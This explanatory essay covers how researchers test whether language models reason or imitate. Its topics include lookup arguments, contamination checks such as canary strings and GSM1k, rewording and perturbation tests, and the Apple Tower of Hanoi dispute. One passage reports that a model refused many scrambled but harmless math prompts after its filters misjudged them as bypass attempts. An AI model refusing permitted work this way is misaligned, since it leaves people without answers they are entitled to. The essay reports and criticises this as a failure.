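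Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, did a similar calculation for conversation. Speech carries roughly 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A larger store also takes longer to search, because signals cannot cross it faster than light. Even if a machine could store one bit in every Planck volume (about 4 × 10^−105 cubic meters), it could sustain only about 27 seconds of conversation. With a more realistic density and a radius of one mile, it could sustain less than six seconds.

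Broad success therefore rules out pure lookup in practice, though it remains logically possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that behavioral tests cannot prove what kind of processing a language model uses, but make the lookup view highly implausible in the cases the paper discusses.

### Mixtures of partial rules

Levesque goes further and argues that once a table of sums is too big to store, any procedure that gives the right sum for every list of numbers is a form of addition, however odd. That seems right for a system that never fails. But language models do fail, and tests cover a limited range, so a model can also score well with a collection of rules that each work some of the time.

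Block anticipated this too. People misread questions and lose interest, so a machine that only had to converse as well as a person could succeed with a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks". Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA used such tricks to imitate a psychiatrist, giving stock responses to words such as "father".

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar when they looked inside four language models released between 2021 and 2024. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and recorded the probability of each answer. To test how much a component mattered, they replaced its output with the output it had produced for an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved.

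Nikankin and colleagues most closely studied an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In each of its later layers, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) were enough to get the arithmetic right. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable as answers. Many weak effects of this kind combined to produce a correct answer such as 158.

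Crude rules can combine to give an exact result. Suppose one rule favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers that end in 8, and a third favors answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three, even though none of the rules subtracts.

A mixture like this can solve problems that were never in the training text, so it is not memorization. But nothing ensures that it will work on numbers its rules do not cover, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues tested older models on numbers up to 1,000 and had them answer without writing out any steps. A current reasoning model can write out the carrying, so their result does not show how such models add. It does make a mixture of partial rules a much more realistic alternative to reasoning than Block's machine.

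### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence and performance, terms that come from Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains competence as a speaker's idealized knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the limited use of that knowledge in practice. A tired person who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Jiang and Zhai apply the distinction to reasoning, where competence is knowing how to solve a kind of problem and performance is what a model does on a given occasion, under given conditions.

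A model can fail a puzzle even when it is able to do the reasoning. Jiang and Zhai gave the model Qwen3.5-27B a limit of about 24,000 tokens for each puzzle about a line of people. Of the answers it finished, 100% were right with one wording and 99.6% with an equivalent wording. When they counted unfinished answers as wrong, the figures dropped to 87.0% and 79.1%. Most of these failures happened because the model ran out of tokens, but someone who saw only the lower figures might conclude that it often applied the rule wrongly. The higher figures may overstate its ability, though, since the puzzles it finished were probably the easier ones.

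Success can be just as misleading, because a model can solve a puzzle about 1,024 people by finding one sentence and ignoring the rest. The puzzles always ask about the people at the two ends of the line. Each of them has only one neighbor and so appears in only one statement, which shows which end they are at. If that statement puts Amy in front of someone, she is at the front of the whole line. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves and do not present the puzzles as a measure of multi-step inference.

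The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame every wrong answer on performance. Block noticed a related problem with the claim that people could converse forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Behavior alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how the mind works. To use the performance excuse fairly, defenders have to name the limit that caused the failures and predict that the failures will disappear when testers remove it.

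Jiang and Zhai also tested another model, GPT-5.4, and limited room to reason explains most of its errors in one test but not in another. On lines of up to 1,024 people, accuracy rose from 77.1% with no reasoning before the answer to 99.9% at the high reasoning setting, so most of the original failures came from answering too quickly. In a separate test with 2,048 people, accuracy at the high setting was 94.0% with one wording but only 65.0% with an equivalent one. The model finished every answer, so running out of room cannot explain those errors.

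### How informative a result is

Probability theory supplies a rule for judging any test of reasoning. A result is informative only as far as it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which determines how much the result should change someone's mind:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the system reasons) / P(result if it imitates)

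Suppose, hypothetically, that a system that reasons has a 0.9 chance of passing a test and a system that relies on shortcuts has a 0.6 chance. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability that the system reasons at 60%. If the testers remove most of the shortcuts, so that a system relying on them has only a 0.1 chance, the ratio rises to 9, and a pass raises the probability to 90% from the same starting point.

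| | Imitator's chance of passing is 0.6 | Imitator's chance of passing is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 9 |
| Probability of reasoning after a pass, starting from 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of reasoning after a pass, starting from 20% | 27% | 69% |
| Probability of reasoning after a failure, starting from 50% | 20% | 10% |

The reasoning system's chance of passing is 0.9 in both columns, so the improvement comes entirely from making the test harder for the imitator. Difficulty by itself does not help, because if harder questions halved both systems' chances of passing, a pass would be just as weak as evidence of reasoning as it was before.

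Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much either, because a shortcut that works on one test will often work on the next. Five passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 if the results were independent, but if the same shortcut works on every test, the later passes add little.

The ratio also depends on the kind of imitation being considered. A long run of right answers on newly generated puzzles about lines of people is strong evidence against memorized answers, but almost none against the shortcut of finding where one end of the line is, because that shortcut would produce the same run.

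Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a real model. Much of the disagreement about benchmark scores is about how well an imitator would score, which depends on what was in the training data and how closely the test resembles it.

### Whether "genuine" adds anything

Some people think the search for genuine reasoning is a mistake. Levesque shows how much a lookup table would have to store, then sides with Turing and concludes that "the behaviour is the real issue". On this view, if a system reliably solves new problems of every relevant kind, calling its reasoning "genuine" adds nothing. Critics could also use the word to dismiss any success they dislike.

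The practical reply is that nobody can test every relevant problem. A table of sums up to 99 + 99 and the method of carrying give the same answers to all 10,000 problems in the table, but only carrying can answer 100 + 1. Someone who knows which one a system uses can predict what it will do with larger numbers. Levesque relies on the same idea when he argues that we say a person who has learned a procedure for adding twenty ten-digit numbers knows how to add because we can see how easily the procedure extends to other lists. In this sense, calling reasoning "genuine" is a prediction about problems that nobody has tried yet, and evidence about the mechanism helps to support it.

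Block makes the stronger claim that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent. McDermott (2013) disagrees in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that engineers might one day write a program that models a human mind, and that software could then convert it into a giant table, much as existing tools rewrite programs to run faster. If the original program was intelligent, it is not obvious to him that the table lacks intelligence.

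According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), others argue that a program compact enough to exist could pass Turing's test only if it contained representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. The paper calls this argument extremely interesting but takes no position on whether efficiency can make the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

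Evaluators can judge a benchmark score without settling this dispute or the separate question of whether a machine understands anything, which John Searle's Chinese room and the later "stochastic parrots" argument address. Block's own example of a chess player called Jones shows why. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His results don't measure his own ability, but a tester who suspected the trick could find out by making him play one grandmaster alone.

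## Checking whether the answers were in the training data

The simplest form of copying occurs when a language model's training data includes a test question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination, and use the word for both exact copies of test items and close variants. It can easily happen by accident, because test questions appear in code repositories, papers and forum posts, and developers collect trillions of tokens of text. Some checks for contamination require access to the training data, while others require only the model's answers.

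### Searching the training text

A developer can search the training data for long runs of text that match a test item. OpenAI looked for sequences of 13 matching words for GPT-3 and matches of 50 characters for GPT-4. This finds verbatim copies but usually misses reworded questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such searches miss. They examined all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. Software first picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test item. A language model then judged whether each passage was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that a model trained on it could solve the test item. At least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, had such a duplicate,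 as did every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its "duplicate" is different code that does the same job. Any large collection of Python code will contain something similar, and most human programmers have seen such code too. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but it shows that MBPP can't test whether a model could work out these functions for itself.

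Spiesberger and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported results. The developers had filtered their data, but the copies remained. Outsiders could discover them only because the data was public. The developers have since fixed the error.

### Marker strings

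Some test makers put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on some text that contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced one.

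That doesn't prove that these models were trained on test questions, because people have also included canary strings in blog posts about evaluation. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter on the strings and uses other methods to remove test items. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions, if someone copied them to a page without the string.

### Looking for traces in the model's behavior

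Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so outsiders can also look for signs of exposure in a model's behavior. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detectors of this kind on 25 models, using cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the text. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases. One sometimes flagged ordinary differences between two sets of text as signs of training, and another needed more text than a typical benchmark contains. The third could not reliably distinguish the part of a benchmark that a model had trained on from the part it had not. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace open records of the training data.

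A detector that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that a detector has an 80% chance of finding, if it raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

smallest detectable share of leaked items ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of test items checked. The detector gives each item a score, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With 400 items and an e of 0.5, the formula gives 2.49/(0.5 × 20), or about 25%, so a leak of 10% of the items would usually escape notice. The formula is only a rough guide, because Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable when the required sample size it gave was small. Still, "no evidence of contamination" means little without some estimate of how large a leak the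 test could miss.

### Comparing old and new problems

Another check compares a model's results on problems published before and after its training data cutoff. When OpenAI first reported GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems, it claimed there was no contamination. Others later showed that the model solved all 10 problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts.

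A drop that sharp is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the training data. A smaller drop is ambiguous because the newer problems may be harder. Finding no drop is also inconclusive, since a new problem may be an old one reworded. The method also requires an accurate end date for the training data, including data from later training stages. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* argues that developers should publish how much their training and test data overlap. That seems right, since usually only they can measure it.

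### GSM1k, a twin of a well-known test

Evaluators can avoid the problem of dates by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They paid people to write problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write an original one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the result GSM1k.

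A twin test is useful only if it is as hard as the original, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems.
- Two older models that were unlikely to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

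Some models did clearly worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap, 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on GSM1k.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, shows how to judge such a gap. It scored 56.6% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 50.4% on GSM1k's 1,205. The two tests contain different problems, so nobody can compare the results question by question, and the standard error of the gap has to combine the uncertainty in both scores:

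standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= √(0.566 × 0.434/1,319 + 0.504 × 0.496/1,205) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points

The gap of about 6 points is three times its standard error, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-4o, the standard error is about 1 point, so its gap of 0.2 points is compatible with no real drop or with one of up to about 2 points.

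A small gap doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on GSM8K. Its developers may have filtered the problems out, or the model may have trained on them but been able to solve them anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to filter the data for only that model.

A large gap doesn't prove that a model memorized the problems either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one model with a gap of 7 points assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit to a test indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Even models with large gaps solved many of the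 new problems. Phi-2 got half of them right, which it could not have done by retrieving answers to GSM8K.

### A larger gap on automata problems

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps on a more technical task. The models had to design deterministic finite automata that accept exactly the strings fitting a description. A deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. The "seen" set had 90 problems whose solutions were available online. The "unseen" set had 180 new problems, of which the researchers wrote 60 by hand and generated 120 from random automata.

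| Model | Seen problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 90 or 180, so the scoring must have used averages or different totals. The gaps are far too large for this to affect the conclusion.

The more serious problem is that the unseen problems were also harder. One seen problem asks for strings whose third-to-last letter is "a". Its unseen counterpart asks for strings whose fourth-to-last letter is "a" and in which "bb" never comes before an "a". All three models solved the first and failed the second, but the second requires keeping track of more. The researchers rated 41% of the unseen problems as hard, and the hard generated ones needed automata with at least 13 states. Unlike GSM1k's creators, they did not match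 the two sets for difficulty.

Shelat and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that success on such tasks mainly reflects memorization, because a model that reasons imperfectly would also do worse on harder problems. Gemini's score on the unseen problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when it was told to try four different methods of construction. The problems were just as unfamiliar as before, so unfamiliarity can't have been the only cause of its failures.

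### Real facts and invented ones

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly by keeping the questions the same and changing the facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions about each, 1,200 in all. They then made ten invented versions of every article, with different people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that, for example, parts still added up to the total and events stayed in order. A model could answer from the text of any version, but its memory of the real facts could help only with the real article.

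All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the facts, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and each drop was larger than chance would plausibly explain. Over all the questions, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. More reasoning does not seem to remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its low reasoning setting and about 4.4 at its medium and high settings.

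Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were reciting remembered answers. If they were, they should often have failed on an invented article by giving the answer that was correct for the real one. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on the reasoning questions, so the researchers infer that direct recall is not the main cause.

That inference is sound, but it does little to explain the successes on the real articles. An invented space program is unlikely to trigger a model's recall of Apollo, so the model would rarely give Apollo's answers even if memory had helped it with the real article. Articles that mixed real and invented facts provide some evidence that memory matters. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose toward half, then partly recovered as the rest became invented too, which suggests that remembered facts interfered with the model's use of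 the text.

The effect is still modest. The best models correctly answered around nine in ten questions about made-up people and events, so they cannot have relied mainly on remembered facts.

### Private tests and a familiar format

A private test keeps models from retrieving memorized answers for as long as its problems stay secret. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies whose commercial models they tested, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

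A model can be familiar with a test even when the test's puzzles are unpublished. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids, and its organizers use unpublished puzzles for official scores. Language models receive the grids as digits instead of colors. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors, yet the model's written reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colors to 3 and 6, and nothing about the digits suggests them.

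The model probably learned this code from the public ARC puzzles and what people have written about them. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They argue that when public and private puzzles are very similar, training on the public ones can overfit a model to the private ones, even though it has never seen them. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised scores. The color code is good evidence that the model had seen this type of puzzle, but not that its score was inflated, because a model can recognize a format without benefiting from it.

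### The item, the type and the skill

People often use "trained on the test" to mean three different things. The training data may have included the item itself, perhaps in other words, which should help mainly with that item. It may have included many items of the same type, with the same format and construction, which should help with the whole test. Or the model may have learned a skill that also works on other types of problems, which should help with related tests as well.

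Spiesberger and colleagues produced something close to each pattern by giving Olmo 3 extra training. They trained it on copies or equivalents of half the questions in a test, then measured its accuracy on that half, on the other half and on a related test. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories.

| Extra training | Half it trained on | Other half | Related test |
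|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MBPP items | +16.6 points | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Exact copies of MuSR items | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| Equivalents of MBPP items | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

When trained on exact copies of MBPP items, the model mostly learned those items. When trained on equivalents of MBPP items, it also improved on a different programming test, as one would expect if it had learned a skill. After training with MuSR, it improved just as much on stories it had not seen, but not on a related set of detective puzzles.

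The last column is the least certain. The model's score on the detective puzzles was close to guessing throughout, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The standard errors for the two changes in programming are over 5 points, so the 6.1-point fall could be luck, and the 11.7-point rise is only slightly larger than luck could plausibly explain.

Even a small amount of training on one type of question can raise scores on other questions of that type. In another experiment, the researchers mixed reworded MuSR items into ordinary training data at a rate of four per test item in every 10,000 examples. They estimate that such duplicates occur naturally at this rate for MBPP. In all three models they tried, accuracy on the other MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates.

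Students also practice on past papers, and a model that has practiced on every common type of task would be very useful. But a claim of general intelligence also covers types of task that the developers did not prepare for, and a score that depends on practice with one type of question is poor evidence of how the model would do on those.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model does equally well on a well-matched new test, it can't be relying on stored answers to the old one. It may still be using a shortcut, as with the puzzles about people in a line, and the more closely the tests match, the more likely the shortcut is to work on both. Suppose most GSM8K problems require every number they mention, and a model has learned to combine all the numbers without checking whether each one is relevant. GSM1k's problems were modeled closely on GSM8K's, so the same shortcut would work on them,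 and the model would score equally well on both tests.

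## Rewording and lengthening the problem

Researchers use perturbation tests to expose shortcuts that a closely matched test would miss. These tests change a problem in a controlled way and check whether the model still solves it. One kind edits the problem. The answer should stay the same if the edit is irrelevant, such as a new name for the person buying apples, and change accordingly if the edit is relevant. The other kind keeps the rules but makes the problem longer, which shows whether a method that works on small cases also works on large ones.

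### Familiar tasks with a rule changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) took tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption behind each one. One example is addition in base nine instead of base ten, so that each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In base nine, 45 + 27 is 73, because 5 + 7 makes one nine to carry, with three left over. Someone who understands carrying can adapt, but someone who relies on remembered sums will tend to give the base-ten answer, 72.

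The study tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven such tasks. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, but mostly better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the new rule, so misunderstanding does not explain its drop in performance. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on procedures tied to a familiar context. But most people would also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten, so a drop alone shows only that practice helps.

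Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of its word problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of the set. Models tended to do somewhat worse on the new versions. In another variant, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, as one would expect from a system that uses every number in a problem.

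A drop in score after adding an irrelevant clause is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop after changing names and numbers, which is often only a few points. Each original score came from a single set of 100 problems, so for a model that is right 85% of the time, luck gives the score a standard error of up to 3.6 points. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that it is then impossible to tell whether a model failed at the logic or at the calculation.

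### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each to remove the trick, which should change the answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that a night has passed.

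Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers recruited 100 adults through Princeton University, and each answered three riddles and three plain questions on paper with no time limit. Alternative answers counted as correct if they were logically valid.

| | Real riddles | Plain questions worded like riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
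| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got a plain question wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. To test whether memory played a role, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to get the plain version wrong. This is good evidence that remembering a riddle helped the models solve the original but made them more likely to fail the plain version.

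However, a model can memorize riddles without making this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, but Gemini did far better than Claude on the plain questions and even beat the average person. The failures were therefore not caused by something all language models share.

The conditions were also poor for reasoning, since none of the models used an extended reasoning mode and the instructions asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some of the plain questions are odd. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. Such a question can seem like a trick, although most people took the plain questions at face value.

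### Competition problems in disguise

Golikov and colleagues tested models that could reason before answering, using 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some changes reversed the order of the words or spelled each word backward. Others mixed in a second problem word by word, or laid the text out in a grid to be read in a zigzag. When a change needed decoding, the instructions explained how to undo it. The mathematics and the answer stayed the same, which avoids the complication that new numbers introduce in GSM-Symbolic.

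GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and some scored zero on certain types of changes. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to bypass its rules. A refusal is still a failure for someone who needs an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

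These tests require decoding as well as mathematics, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean weaker mathematical reasoning. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the zigzag ran along the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the extra failures must have come from reading the grid or from the effort that reading took.

The high scores also do not rule out memorization. GPT-5.4's result shows that its success does not depend on the usual layout, but the original AIME problems and their answers are public. A model that had memorized the solutions could do just as well once it had decoded the questions into their original text.

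### Getting both wordings right

An average score can hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. Jiang and Zhai presented each of their puzzles about people in a line in two equivalent wordings and counted the share of pairs in which a model got both right (R), both wrong (D) or only one right (U). These shares add up to 1, and

average accuracy = R + U/2

On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both wordings right 56.8% of the time and only one right 32.7% of the time. Its average accuracy was therefore 56.8 + 32.7/2, or about 73%. That average alone doesn't show that GPT-4.1 got only one wording right in nearly a third of the pairs.

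Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. But rewriting every statement reduced GPT-4.1's agreement by 12.4 points more than shuffling the statements did, so chance does not explain all of it. Changing the relation from "in front of" and "behind" to "left of" and "right of" lowered its accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

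GPT-4.1 answered without extended reasoning. On its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both wordings 99.4% of the time on lines of up to 1,024 people. This fits the small drops that Golikov and colleagues found in the best reasoning models. Sensitivity to wording is real, but much of the evidence comes from quick answers or weaker models.

Jiang and Zhai also tried to correct the weakness by training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on other relations and keeping "in front of" and "behind" for the test. Supervised finetuning on example answers brought its accuracy to 100% on the relations it had practiced, but accuracy on the test relation rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test relation to 81.2%. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so this was not a fair comparison. Still, reinforcement learning taught the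 model something it could apply to words it had not practiced, which it could not have done with memorized answers alone. The improvement was mostly on shorter lines, and on the longest ones the model's two answers agreed less often than chance would predict.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about longer problems began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published a paper arguing that reasoning models break down once puzzles become large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, preferred puzzles to mathematics benchmarks because they could control the difficulty and because leaked problems might distort the benchmark scores. People had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, for example, while the models did worse, perhaps because the older problems were in their training data. The team used four puzzles:

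- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway point. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into a single empty space or jumping over a checker of the other color.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
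- In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

A program checked every move. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the last two with up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored close to zero.

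Two further results suggested that token limits did not fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning instead of more, although most were far below their token limits. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping did not help, even though following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

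A puzzle's size did not predict its difficulty very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed after about four moves on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen fewer of them. If so, this supports the view that familiarity matters, but nobody outside the companies could check most of the training data.

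### The chance of a flawless run

A near-zero score on a long puzzle does not require a sudden loss of ability, because one illegal move ruins the whole solution. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver first moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

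The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, and never recovers from an error. Its chance of solving the puzzle in the minimum number of moves is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With 99.9% accuracy per move, this is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, for ten disks and 0.999^32,767, or about 6 in 10^15, for fifteen.

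The solution also has to fit within the model's output limit. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% | 90% |
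| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | 6 in 10^15 | 3.8% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will usually succeed with eight disks and almost always fail with twelve, even though its accuracy per move is the same. To have an even chance with fifteen disks, it could average no more than about one error in 47,000 moves. This calculation is a simplification, because Shojaee and colleagues accepted solutions with unnecessary moves and a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake before it answers.

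### Impossible puzzles and output limits

One of Lawsen's two main objections to the Apple study was plainly right. Shojaee and colleagues had included impossible river crossings, with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. A boat for two can carry at most three pairs across safely, and a boat for three can carry at most five, so failing to solve these puzzles should not count against a model.

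The revised Apple paper leaves out river crossings with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because most models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable. That is a fair reply about those models, but not every model had this weakness. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

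The large puzzle is easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone has crossed. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work and the solver has to search for one. Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs therefore shows that a model can carry out a long routine reliably, while the smaller puzzle is a better test of planning.

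Lawsen also objected that output limits explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. A 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen, so failures on the largest puzzles were unavoidable. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed every puzzle with more than twelve disks. But the models they tested were failing at around eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen replies that models may stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and cites an output that included a statement that it was stopping to keep the answer short. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists but not illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move on an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40.

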